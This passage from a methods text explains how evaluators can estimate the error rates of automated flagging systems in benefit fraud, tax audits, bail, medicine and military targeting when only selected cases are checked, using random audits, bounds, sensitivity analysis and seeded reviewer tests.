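The US Department of Labor's Benefits Accuracy Measurement program checks states' decisions on unemployment benefits by having auditors investigate a random sample of claims in every state. The auditors look for mistakes by the claimant and by the agency, in both eligibility and the amount paid. *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance* (Young, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2022) analyzes 785,159 of these cases from 2002 to 2018, or about 900 per state per year.

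The program was still the standard audit when they wrote, but US law treats the errors it finds unequally. Congress requires states to show that they are finding and correcting overpayments, and has no matching requirement for people who were wrongly denied or underpaid. Young and colleagues trained models on the audit data to predict both kinds of error, and every model did relatively poorly on underpayments. Giving underpayments more weight in training improved the best model's detection of them, but made it worse on correct claims and overpayments.

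A general sample like this is also a weak test of a fraud-flagging system. If a state's system flags 2 percent of claims, a sample of 900 will include about 18 flagged claims. With so few, an estimated precision of 50 percent has a margin of error of 23 points either way. Michigan's false fraud findings could have gone largely unnoticed in such a sample, but a separate draw of 400 flagged claims would have exposed them at once. Sweden has also checked benefits at random, and Britain's fraud estimates come from a similar sample.

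### Audits that learn while they enforce

A random audit takes up investigators' time on people who mostly owe nothing. Bandit methods are designed to reduce that time. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler learns a machine's payout only by playing it, and has to divide the money between the machine that looks best and others that might be better. Similarly, a tax agency learns whether a return understates the tax owed only by auditing it.

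Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested such methods on records of past IRS audits. In each simulated year, a method could pick 600 returns. The goals were to recover as much tax as possible and to estimate the average underreporting across all returns, including those it did not pick.

The simplest method, called greedy, always audits the returns with the highest predicted underreporting. Epsilon-greedy sets aside a fixed share of the audits for random picks. The team's own method, adaptive bin sampling, works in four steps:

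1. It audits a set number of returns with the highest predictions.
2. It sorts the rest into bins of similar predicted risk.
3. It fills the remaining places by drawing bins at random, favoring high-risk bins, and then drawing a return at random within the bin.
4. It weights the results by the inverse of the selection probabilities.

In the table, bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and spread is their standard deviation over repeated runs. Both are percentages of the true value.

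| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the random picks alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, tuned for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
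| Adaptive bins, tuned for less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive bins recovered more than three times as much tax as random picks. Their estimate is unbiased by design, but its spread is about twice as wide. Returns that the model scores as low-risk have a small chance of selection, so the few that turn out to have a lot of unreported tax carry very large weights and can shift the estimate substantially. This would affect miss rates most, because they depend on those returns.

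The greedy method's estimates were close together but wrong, which is more dangerous because an agency would trust the stable figures. Epsilon-greedy with a model-based estimate is harder to dismiss, since its typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 10 percent, compared with 15 percent for purely random picks. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased methods undesirable because such methods come with no guarantee. The researchers could measure the bias only because their test data contained the true answer, which an agency in the field does not have. A separate random sample is safer for an evaluator whose results an institution may dispute, even if a small sample gives wide margins of error.

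### Burden, cost and investigators who know

Almost everyone in the unflagged sample is innocent (996 of 1,000 people in the example), and the system gave no reason to suspect them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap* calls research audits "more burdensome" than others. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

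An agency can reduce this harm by starting with records it already holds, contacting people only if those records leave a question open, and continuing to pay benefits during the check. The agency should also compare the burden of the audit with that of the system itself, which flags 4,900 honest people in the example. If the audit helps the agency cut that number by a fifth, about 980 fewer honest people will be flagged each time the system runs, which is roughly the number burdened by the audit.

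The cost of a check depends on how thorough it has to be. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of an audit at $23.09 for most EITC returns and $369.70 for those with substantial business income. At those rates, 1,000 checks would cost about $23,000 to $370,000, though the IRS's random audits cost more because they go through a return almost line by line. In cheaper audits done by mail, the IRS generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not reply. An evaluator should record these cases as unclear, since a missing reply doesn't prove the claim was wrong.

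Investigators who know that a case was randomly selected may expect to find nothing and stop early, which makes the system's miss rate look too low. To prevent this, an agency can mix random cases into the normal workload with identical paperwork and hide the system's score. This is hard for the IRS because examiners can recognize a random audit by its thoroughness. The IRS instead compares its examiners with one another and estimates what the best of them would have found. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of yearly underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, which implies that the random audits missed nearly half of it.

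The adjustment can be wrong in either direction, as IRS officials told GAO. It leaves out anything that every examiner misses, and it can spread an examiner's false findings to other cases. In a pilot study, two groups of IRS examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally found different problems. An evaluator can at least measure this disagreement by having a second team repeat some of the checks.

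### Sampling nominations before a strike

In military targeting, the best time for a random audit is after a target is nominated and before the strike, while the person is alive and the evidence is intact. The evaluator draws names from the list of nominations and gives them to independent analysts for the reference check. The army delays strikes on those targets until the analysts finish. The evaluator should also draw from the nominations that reviewers rejected, to estimate how many correct ones they reject.

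The Lavender check that Israeli officers described was a version of this, limited to flagged people. If analysts had checked 300 names and found no mistakes, the full list of 37,000 could still have contained up to about 370 wrong names, by the rule of three.

If the army strikes some targets within minutes of nomination, a sample of pending nominations will contain only the slower cases, which may be better documented. To include the faster cases, the evaluator can have the system save a copy of the evidence at each nomination and sample from those copies later. Checking the copies shows whether the evidence supported the nomination, although the evidence itself may have been wrong.

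An army could in principle sample unflagged people when a system rates almost everyone, as the officers said Lavender did. But its intelligence staff would have to investigate thousands of people whom nobody suspects, and a mistaken finding could put one of them on the target list. The army would have to bar any use of the results for targeting, and outsiders would have little way to verify that it had.

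Someone has to investigate a strike to learn who was in the house when the bomb fell, because checking a sample of nominations can't show this. Journalists have investigated a sample of air strikes, but such investigations are possible only where investigators can reach the site and find witnesses.

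## Estimating error rates when the institution chose which cases to check

Most evaluators get cases that investigators picked for their own reasons, perhaps because the evidence looked strong or the sums were large, rather than a random sample. Suppose the agency in the earlier example checked 3,000 of its 6,500 flagged claims in this way, confirmed fraud in 900, and reported that 30 percent of its flags were right.

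In the full table, which the evaluator cannot see, 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are correct, so precision is 24.6 percent. The caseworkers chose the stronger files to check, and only 700 of the 3,500 flags they did not check, or 20 percent, are correct.

### Outcomes that a decision reveals

Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, write the problem with two variables. *D* is the institution's decision and *Y* is the outcome. If *D* = 1, the evaluator sees whether *Y* is 0 or 1. If *D* = 0, *Y* is missing. For flagged claims, *D* = 1 means that a caseworker checked the claim and *Y* = 1 means that it was fraudulent, so

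precision = P(*Y*=1 | *D*=1) × P(*D*=1) + P(*Y*=1 | *D*=0) × P(*D*=0)

In the example, precision is 0.30 × 0.46 plus the unknown share of unchecked flags that are right × 0.54. Precision equals the confirmed share of checked flags, 0.30, only if the unchecked flags are right exactly as often as the checked ones.

Medical researchers have long called this problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites a 1983 article by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on what happens when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients. Suppose a blood test catches 80 of 100 sick patients. Doctors order a biopsy for nine in ten patients who test positive and one in ten who test negative. The biopsies find disease in 72 patients who tested positive and 2 who tested negative, so the blood test appears to catch 97 percent of sick patients.

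In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the issue to machine learning using bail decisions, where *D* = 1 means the judge released the defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) encountered the same gap when they compared an algorithm with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

### What the counts alone allow

An evaluator who knows nothing about how the caseworkers chose which flags to check can still calculate bounds on precision. It is 14 percent (900 out of 6,500) if none of the 3,500 unchecked flags is right, and 68 percent (4,400 out of 6,500) if all of them are.

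Knowing how the caseworkers chose which flags to check narrows the range. If their instructions told them to start with the strongest files, the unchecked flags are probably right no more often than the checked ones. Suppose the evaluator also judges that the unchecked flags are right at least half as often as the checked ones. Then between 15 and 30 percent of the 3,500 unchecked flags are right, or 525 to 1,050 claims, and precision is between 22 and 30 percent. The upper limit assumes that caseworkers followed the instructions and could tell strong files from weak ones. The lower limit is a guess, and the evaluator should label it as one.

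Unlike a margin of error, the range between these bounds does not narrow as the sample grows. If the agency processed ten times as many flags and checked them in the same way, the bounds would stay at 14 and 68 percent. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that the same holds for more complex measures of error. Only different checks or stronger assumptions can narrow the range.

### Filling in the gaps from recorded features

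A common remedy is to predict the missing outcomes from what the files contain:

1. Sort the flags into groups with similar recorded features.
2. Calculate how often the checked flags in each group were right.
3. Apply that rate to the unchecked flags in the same group.

Suppose the files record how far a claimant's reported earnings differ from the employer's figures.

| Mismatch in earnings | Flags | Checked | Confirmed | Rate | Estimated correct flags |
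|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,500 | 2,000 | 760 | 38% | 950 |
| Small | 4,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 560 |
| Total | 6,500 | 3,000 | 900 | 30% | 1,510 |

The estimated precision is 1,510 out of 6,500, or 23 percent, which is much closer to the truth than 30 percent. The evaluator could also weight the checked flags, counting those with a large mismatch 1.25 times each and those with a small mismatch four times each. Both methods give the same answer with two groups, but with hundreds of features, the first relies on a model of the outcome and the second on a model of the caseworkers' choices. "Doubly robust" estimators, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) builds on, combine the two models and give the right answer in large samples if either is correct.

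All of these methods assume that, among flags with the same recorded features, the checked and unchecked ones are right equally often. If so, statisticians call the unchecked outcomes "missing at random". Lenders make a similar assumption when they estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, also make the missing-at-random assumption, and warn that comparisons between groups of people can be especially misleading without the correction.

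The assumption that checked and unchecked claims with similar files have the same fraud rate fails when caseworkers act on information missing from the file. Suppose there are 1,000 unflagged claims with no mismatch. Caseworkers check only 20 of them, after tip-offs from neighbors or employers, and find 12 frauds, a rate of 60 percent. The other 980 claims contain four. If the evaluator applies the 60 percent rate to the whole group, the estimate is 600 frauds, when the true number is 16.

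Khan and colleagues allow for unrecorded information by jointly modeling whether the institution's decision reveals the outcome and what the outcome is. Unrecorded factors may influence both. The method still assumes that those factors are independent of the recorded ones, which would be false if, for example, tip-offs were more common about people in cash businesses. They applied the method to data on police stops.

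### When the correction needs information nobody recorded

Schubert and colleagues found that selective testing can make a model rank people backwards. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

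Among catheterized patients, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test, and checked for major cardiac events over the next 30 days. The AUC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors usually order an invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be sick. A model trained on tested patients, with the ECG as its only input, will associate a normal ECG with higher risk, which is wrong for untested patients.

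The researchers tested corrections in a simulation, where the true outcomes were known. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.378. Weighting by each patient's chance of being tested, as estimated from the model's own input, left the AUC at 0.378. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on the clinical signal missing from the model's input, raised it to 0.638. An evaluator with only the recorded inputs could not have made this second correction.

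The hospital results are harder to interpret than the simulation because the researchers used different outcomes for the two groups of patients. A separate model, trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur without changes on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310 for cardiac events among untested patients. Its AUC for the same outcome was also below chance among catheterized patients, at 0.402, so selective testing may explain only part of the failure among untested patients.

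Models trained on types of heart attack that are more visible on an ECG kept an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. Fraud evaluators can also separate types of fraud by how visible they are in the system's data. A system that reads only wage records can detect unreported wages but not an undeclared partner, so its errors on the two kinds of fraud need separate estimates.

### Comparing examiners who check more and less

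If an agency assigns flags to examiners at random, each examiner receives a fair sample of the whole. Differences in how many flags they check then provide information that the recorded features cannot. Suppose the 3,000 checks came from three groups of examiners:

| Examiners | Flags received | Checked | Confirmed | Confirmed share of checks | Bounds on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least thorough | 3,650 | 1,095 (30%) | 365 | 33% | 10–80% |
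| Middle | 2,200 | 1,320 (60%) | 385 | 29% | 18–58% |
| Most thorough | 650 | 585 (90%) | 150 | 26% | 23–33% |

Each group received a random share of the flags, so the last row's bounds apply to the whole system. They are far narrower than 14 to 68 percent, but the group in that row received only 650 flags, so sampling error widens the range to roughly 20 to 37 percent.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same logic for a method they named contraction, which tests whether an algorithm would decide better than the people it might replace. In the bail setting it works as follows:

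1. Find the most lenient judge, whose decisions reveal the most outcomes. Suppose this judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants.
2. Rank those 900 by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number released matches that of a stricter judge, say 700 of 1,000.
4. Compare failures. If 90 of the remaining 700 missed their court date, against 120 of the 700 whom the stricter judge released, the algorithm chose better.

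With contraction, the evaluator never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. The estimates can also be noisy because they use only one caseload or a few. In a fraud agency, the most thorough examiners take the place of the most lenient judge, and contraction can show whether a new score would have picked a better set of 300 claims from the 585 they checked.

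The evaluator can learn more by comparing all three groups. Raising the share of flags checked from 30 to 60 percent raises the confirmed share of all flags from 10 to 17.5 percent, so about 25 percent of the additional checks find fraud. Between 60 and 90 percent, about 19 percent of the additional checks find fraud. If this share keeps falling, at most 19 percent of the last tenth of flags are right, and precision across all flags lies between 23.1 and 24.9 percent before sampling error. This calculation assumes that the more thorough examiners check everything the others would have checked, plus more.

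In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed related tools to study what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random.

These comparisons are valid only if cases are assigned to examiners at random. Agencies often send difficult files to specialists, and night-shift staff may see different cases from their colleagues. Examiners also have to be equally good at recognizing fraud. If those who check more cases are also more skilled, they will confirm more frauds partly because their checks are better. If every examiner skips the same kind of claim, the comparison provides no evidence about claims of that kind.

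### How different could the unchecked flags be?

When an evaluator suspects that unrecorded information influenced the choice of cases but cannot measure it, sensitivity analysis shows how much it could matter. Mansouri sets a limit, Γ (gamma), on how far the odds of an outcome may differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded features. The odds are the probability that a flag is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If checked flags are right with probability *p*, unchecked ones are right with a probability between

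*p* / (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

Ignoring the earnings mismatch for now, *p* is 0.30.

| Γ | Unchecked flags that are right | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 18–46% | 23–39% |
| 3 | 13–56% | 21–44% |
| 5 | 8–68% | 18–51% |

The table also shows what would have to be true for a given precision to hold. If the vendor claims that most of the system's flags are right, precision must be above 50 percent. For it to reach even 50 percent, the odds that an unchecked flag is right would have to be 4.8 times the odds for a checked one. The vendor would need a very good explanation for that difference, because caseworkers had been told to start with the strongest files.

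Evaluators cannot learn the true Γ from the checked cases, but they can look for a rough benchmark among the recorded features. In the earlier table, the odds of fraud are 3.8 times higher for large mismatches than for small ones. If an unrecorded tip-off could matter as much as the mismatch, a Γ of 2 is hard to defend. Publishing the whole table is better than picking one row, especially if the institution chooses the row. Other restrictions are possible, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* credits Rambachan and colleagues with a general framework for calculating bounds under several of them.

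### Treating experts' agreement as the answer

Some kinds of case are never checked because every expert dismisses them. Weighting the checked cases cannot fix this, because none of them are of these kinds. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in the missing outcomes with the decision the experts agree on.

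One study used 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and if a report isn't investigated, the records don't show whether authorities later removed the child from the home. The method first trains a model to predict the call workers' decisions. If the predicted chance of an investigation is below 5 percent, the method labels the case as one in which no removal would have followed. It then weights the remaining cases in the usual way.

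On the real data, this barely changed the measured performance, because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss. The researchers also built a partly artificial version of the data in which the experts' confident dismissals were correct by design. On that version, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal this.

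In most agencies only one expert sees each case, so an evaluator cannot directly observe whether experts would agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, infer agreement by testing whether a model's prediction of an expert's decision depends on the past choices of many experts or only a few.

Experts can also agree because they share a mistake. Suppose all caseworkers believe that pensioners do not commit fraud, and dismiss 1,000 flags on pensioners without checking. The method counts all of these flags as false. If 200 were correct, the estimate of precision is three points too low, and the experts' agreement makes it look reliable. In targeting, the estimate can be too high if analysts share a loose definition of a militant, as may have happened with Lavender.

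The 2021 paper acknowledges that the observed data cannot show whether the experts agree because of knowledge or bias. It proposes comparing the experts' decisions across demographic groups, but describes this check as inconclusive. Sending a few dozen of the unanimously dismissed cases for a proper reference check would be more informative.

### What later audits revealed in Italy

Sometimes an institution later checks cases it had first passed over. *Refining public policies with machine learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2024) uses these later checks to study how Italy's tax agency chooses whom to audit. The data cover about 19 million tax returns from sole proprietors and 257,701 audits. The agency audits only about 2 percent of these returns, but it has five years to do so, and the return does not change in that time.

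The researchers trained a model on 80 percent of the audited taxpayers and tested it on the rest. They treated audits in the first three years as the agency's original choice. They then removed the 10 percent of those audits with the lowest predicted evasion and replaced them in several ways.

| What replaces the removed audits | Change in evasion detected | Change in evasion recovered |
|---|---|---|
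| Nothing | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| The most promising returns among those audited in years four and five | +39% | +29% |
| The most promising returns overall, including those never audited | +83% | +65% |

The first row needs no assumption, because the agency had audited all the removed returns. It shows that the agency could drop a tenth of its audits and lose very little. The lowest-ranked 9 percent recovered less than the €1,700 an audit costs.

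In the third row, the replacements also have real audit results. The last row relies on the model's predictions for returns that nobody examined, and Battaglini and colleagues call it speculative. Ignoring the selective labels problem would thus have more than doubled the estimated gain. The larger figure may still be right, because it draws on a much bigger pool of returns, and the 2022 working-paper version attributes most of the difference to that larger pool.

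The 39 percent figure has its own weakness, which is that an agency using the model in year one would not know which returns its auditors would pick in year four. If those auditors relied on signs of evasion that were not in the data, the returns they picked would contain more evasion than other returns with the same prediction. Battaglini and colleagues found no systematic difference between early and late audits once they accounted for predicted evasion, and officials told them that the selection criteria stay the same over time. Both pieces of evidence concern only audited returns, so they don't show how the never-audited returns compare.

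The gain also depends on whom the agency is willing to audit. When the researchers allowed replacements only from the same income bracket or business sector, the increase in detected evasion fell from 39 to 18 percent.

A fraud agency could estimate precision by later checking some of the flags it had passed over. If it checked 400 of 3,500 such flags and confirmed 80, or 20 percent, applying that rate to all 3,500 would give an overall precision of 24.6 percent. This works only if the 400 are typical of the 3,500, so it matters why the agency returned to them.

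### Choosing between systems while outcomes are missing

An evaluator choosing between two systems may not need an error rate for either. Suppose each system flags 6,500 claims, and 6,000 of these are the same. The shared flags add the same number of correct flags to both systems, so the evaluator needs outcomes only for the 1,000 claims that just one system flags. If 200 of the first system's 500 separate flags are right and 100 of the second's are, the first system's precision is about 1.5 percentage points higher.

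*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this kind of comparison to the fairness-accuracy frontier. A system is on this frontier if no alternative can improve accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without making another of these three worse. The paper tests whether some possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing system on the frontier. If none would, it constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

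This result holds however the institution chose its cases. It requires measuring accuracy as the share of correct decisions and fairness as equal rates of being flagged. An evaluator can calculate the flag rates without any outcomes. The October 2026 draft contains no real-world application.

Mansouri gives an example in which an evaluator cannot tell from the records which of two systems makes fewer errors. One system labels every case negative and the other labels every case positive. The evaluator knows the outcome for a quarter of cases, half of them positive, so each system has a 50 percent error rate on the known cases. If all the hidden cases are negative, the first system is wrong in 12.5 percent of all cases and the second in 87.5 percent. If they are all positive, the two error rates are reversed.

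Mansouri focuses on the size of a system's worst errors, which an average can hide, and measures it with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst cases (for example, the worst 5 percent). For a chosen Γ, the paper derives the exact range of values compatible with the data, then widens it for sampling error. If the upper end is below a regulator's limit, the system passes for every set of hidden outcomes that Γ permits. A system whose whole range is below another's has the lower tail risk. Both conclusions are guaranteed only if the chosen Γ permits the actual hidden outcomes.

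### Which missing outcomes are worth paying for

If the range is too wide for a decision, the evaluator has to obtain more outcomes. Mansouri ranks cases with hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty checking each one would remove per unit of cost. A case ranks high if its outcome is hard to predict, would greatly change the measured loss, and costs little to check. In an experiment on loans with known outcomes, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16 percent of the hidden ones in this order. This removed a median of 61 percent of the estimated uncertainty about the worst errors, compared with 16 percent when recovering outcomes at random.

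The same rule applies to precision. With Γ = 2, the probability that an unchecked flag is right is between 23 and 55 percent if the earnings mismatch is large, and between 8 and 25 percent if it is small. Checking a flag with a large mismatch removes nearly twice as much uncertainty, so the evaluator should check those flags first unless each check also costs nearly twice as much.

But the comparison with random recovery understates the value of random checks. In Mansouri's model, a revealed outcome removes the uncertainty about that case and leaves the limits on all the others unchanged. An evaluator who draws cases at random can also generalize from them to the rest. If the agency checked 500 of the unchecked flags with large mismatches, the range for precision at Γ = 2 would shrink from about 10 points to 8. If it instead checked 500 drawn at random from all 3,500 unchecked flags, it could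 estimate precision to within about 2 points either way and would not need Γ. Mansouri's ranking is more useful when a random draw is impossible, for example because outside records exist for only some of the people.

### Fraud, threats and strikes

| Method | Fraud | Threats | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds from counts alone | Yes | Yes, often very wide | Yes, often very wide |
| Imputing from recorded features | If the files hold what caseworkers knew | If officers left similar people alone | Rarely |
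| Contraction and examiner comparisons | If the agency assigns cases at random | If officers differ and some flagged people go free | No |
| Sensitivity analysis | Yes | Yes, with little basis for choosing Γ | Yes, with almost no basis for choosing Γ |
| Experts' agreement | With spot checks | As a separate, weaker kind of evidence | No, if the experts share the army's labels |

All of the methods can work for fraud, because an agency can usually still find out whether an unchecked claim was fraudulent. Agencies also handle enough cases to compare examiners. The miss rate is still hard to estimate, because caseworkers seldom check unflagged claims and often do so only after a tip-off. Successful appeals do not make up for the missing checks, because the people who appeal are also a selected sample.

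For threat flags, the way to estimate error rates depends on what the flag predicts. If it predicts a weapon in a bag, a search shows whether the flag was right, and the problem resembles fraud detection. If it predicts a future attack, restraining the person prevents anyone from observing whether they would have attacked, as detention does in bail cases. Contraction was designed for that situation, but it works only if some officers let many flagged people go and the outcome is common enough to count. Suppose one traveler in a million is an attacker, and flagged travelers are a hundred times as likely as the average traveler to be one. Among 1,000 flagged people whom officers left alone, there would most likely be no attack.

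The system may also change the outcomes of people who are left alone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination, in which a deployed policy influences both what people do and whose outcomes are observed. Where only expert judgement is available, evaluators can follow *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, which separates patients whose outcomes are certain from those whose outcomes doctors had to estimate. A single error rate for both groups would not show how much of it depended on the doctors' opinions.

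Nearly every one of these assumptions fails for military strikes. Armies do not assign targets to commanders at random, and commanders on different fronts face different enemies. No unit investigates 90 percent of its strikes, so contraction lacks the thorough examiner it needs as a starting point. Investigated strikes tend to be those with surviving witnesses, accessible sites or public attention, and they may differ from the rest in ways that no file records. The analysts whose agreement might be used in place of the truth often work from the same intelligence and definition of a militant.

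The remaining option is to put bounds on the error rate. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes, chose 100 to investigate and found that 20 of those had hit a misidentified person, the share of all strikes with such an error is between 2 and 92 percent. The army could learn more before a strike by assigning nominated targets to analysts at random and comparing how often each analyst rejects them. Large differences would show that approval depends on who reviews the file, but not which analyst is right.

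## Using cases whose truth is known to test the system and its reviewers

When two analysts disagree about a target, cases whose truth is known can show which of them errs more often. A seeded test mixes such cases with real ones and records how the system or its reviewers handle them. The reviewers need testing first, because most of the error rates calculated so far assume that the reference check is right.

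### Correcting for reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of flags and confirm 90 percent of them. Some of the confirmed flags may be wrong, and some of the rejected ones may be right. Let *p* be the system's true precision, *s* the share of right flags that reviewers confirm, and *w* the share of wrong flags that they also confirm. The share of all flags they confirm, *q*, is then

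*q* = *sp* + *w*(1 − *p*)

and solving for precision gives

*p* = (*q* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain when it works in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If reviewers confirm 90 percent of all flags, and would confirm 98 percent of correct flags and 50 percent of incorrect ones, true precision is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 83 percent. If they would confirm 70 percent of incorrect flags instead, true precision is 71 percent.

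| Wrong flags that reviewers confirm | True precision if they confirm 90% of all flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 85% | 38% |

The less critical reviewers are, the more the result depends on *w*. If they confirm right and wrong flags at the same rate, their verdicts contain no information about precision, and the formula divides by zero. Israeli officers said that reviewers of Lavender's targets checked only that the target was a man, which comes close to this. The formula can also return a negative precision if the inputs are inconsistent. Reviewers who confirm 98 percent of right flags and 95 percent of wrong ones must confirm at least 95 percent overall, so an overall rate of 90 percent is impossible. Such a result usually means that somebody measured *s* and *w* on cases unlike the ones under review.

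An evaluator can measure *s* and *w* by seeding the reviewers' queue:

1. Collect closed cases that independent evidence has settled, such as payroll records. Include both right and wrong flags.
2. Remove the outcome and everything added to the file after the flag.
3. Mix the files into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers cannot recognize them.
4. Record how many of the right and wrong flags the reviewers confirm.
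5. Intercept the seeded files before anyone acts on them.

The evaluator then has three sources of sampling error instead of one. With *n* real flags, *m* seeded right flags and *r* seeded wrong flags, the variance of the corrected precision is

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)*p*²/*m* + *w*(1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (*s* − *w*)²

With 300 real flags and 100 seeded flags of each kind, the corrected estimate of 83 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points. The uncorrected estimate of 90 percent is biased, although its margin of error is only 3.4 points.

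Unflagged cases need the same correction, but the result is more sensitive to errors in the assumed rate of false findings. If checkers in the earlier audit caught every real fraud but also wrongly recorded fraud in one of every 200 honest claims, they would report about nine frauds per 1,000 unflagged claims when there were really four. The formula would then give (0.009 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005), or 0.4 percent, which is the true rate. If the evaluator instead believed the false-finding rate was one in 125, the estimate would fall to 0.1 percent. The evaluator would need thousands of seeded honest claims to tell those two rates apart.

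Closed cases are often clearer than others, so reviewers may catch seeded errors more easily than real ones. If they confirm 30 percent of the seeded wrong flags but 50 percent of the real wrong flags, the evaluator will report a precision of 88 percent instead of 83. Edwards and colleagues let the two rates vary by type of case when reviewers do better on some types than others. A fraud evaluator could correct wage mismatches and undeclared partners separately, then combine the results.

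### Why reviewers repeat the system's mistakes

Reviewers who see a flag may defer to it, especially when they have only seconds to decide, as Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits*. Reviewers can also repeat the system's mistake without deferring to the flag, because they read the same records as the system. If a militant has given away his phone, as in the Lavender cases, an analyst who consults only the phone register will identify the wrong man too.

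Blind double review, in which two reviewers see neither the system's score nor each other's verdict, deals with the first problem. The queue has to include unflagged cases, or the reviewers will know that the system flagged every file they open. Blinding can't correct errors in a register that both reviewers use.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the reviewers' error rates without any known cases. They fit a latent class model, which treats the truth as a hidden category, to find the precision and error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Two reviewers are too few because their verdicts supply only three independent numbers, while there are five unknowns, namely the precision and each reviewer's two error rates. With three reviewers, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

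Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 flags, of which 800 are right. Each reviewer confirms 95 percent of the right flags and 30 percent of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Reviewers who confirm | Right flags | Wrong flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 686 | 5 | 691 |
| Two | 108 | 38 | 146 |
| One | 6 | 88 | 94 |
| None | 0 | 69 | 69 |

The evaluator sees only the totals. A majority vote would count 837 flags as correct, but the true number is 800. The model recovers that number and both error rates, as long as the reviewers do better than chance.

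Now suppose that 100 of those 800 flags are also wrong, but rest on a false entry in a register that all three reviewers trust. The reviewers treat these flags as they treat right ones, so the totals stay the same. The model still fits perfectly and its estimate of precision is still 80 percent, although the true figure is now 70 percent. It also estimates that reviewers confirm 30 percent of wrong flags, when the true figure is 52 percent. Adding reviewers who trust the same register would make the wrong answer look more certain. To find the error, the evaluator needs a reviewer with a different source, or seeded cases with known false entries in the register.

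### Expert estimates of outcomes that never happened

When cardiac-arrest patients die after doctors withdraw life support, no one can check whether they would have recovered. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists about 1,431 patients who had died after such a decision, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four specialists discussed each case by video, and each specialist then separately estimated the patient's chance of leaving the hospital alive and conscious if treatment had continued.

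Every specialist put the chance of recovery below 1 percent in 36 percent of cases, and at 1 percent or more in another 16 percent. In the remaining 48 percent, they disagreed about whether it was below 1 percent, even after 1,032 expert-hours of review. The review still narrows the possibilities. Counting every uncertain patient as a potential recovery would have raised the share of good outcomes from 26 to 86 percent, a range that Elmer and colleagues consider too wide to be useful.

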